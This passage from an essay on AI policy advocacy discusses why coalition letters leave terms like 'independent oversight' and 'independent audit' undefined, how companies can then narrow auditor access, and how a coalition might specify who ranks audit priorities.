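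Coalitions may also have good reasons to be vague. In Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), dozens of groups urged Congress to consider "stronger statutory safeguards and independent oversight". The signers included the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance for Secure AI, which work on risks from advanced AI, as well as Humane Intelligence, Common Cause and the Black Voters Matter Fund. The letter did not define independent oversight, and a precise definition might have led some groups not to sign. Leaving the term vague to keep the coalition broad was reasonable, because the letter's main request was an investigation.

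Leaving "independent audit" undefined causes problems when someone turns the phrase into law. Casper and colleagues observe that calls for audits often don't specify what kind of access auditors should have, and that companies have lobbied to limit it. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. If a coalition doesn't define a term, those who can afford to attend every meeting about the bill may define it instead.

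The safe-harbor letter avoided this problem by specifying the protection it wanted and leaving open which harms researchers would study. Its signers never had to rank their concerns, because a promise not to sue a bias researcher takes nothing away from someone studying weapons. Audits do require a ranking, because auditors' time and legislators' attention are limited. A coalition that can't agree on a ranking could still agree on who will make it, such as a panel with members from both communities, and write that into the text before the company hiring the auditor decides for them.
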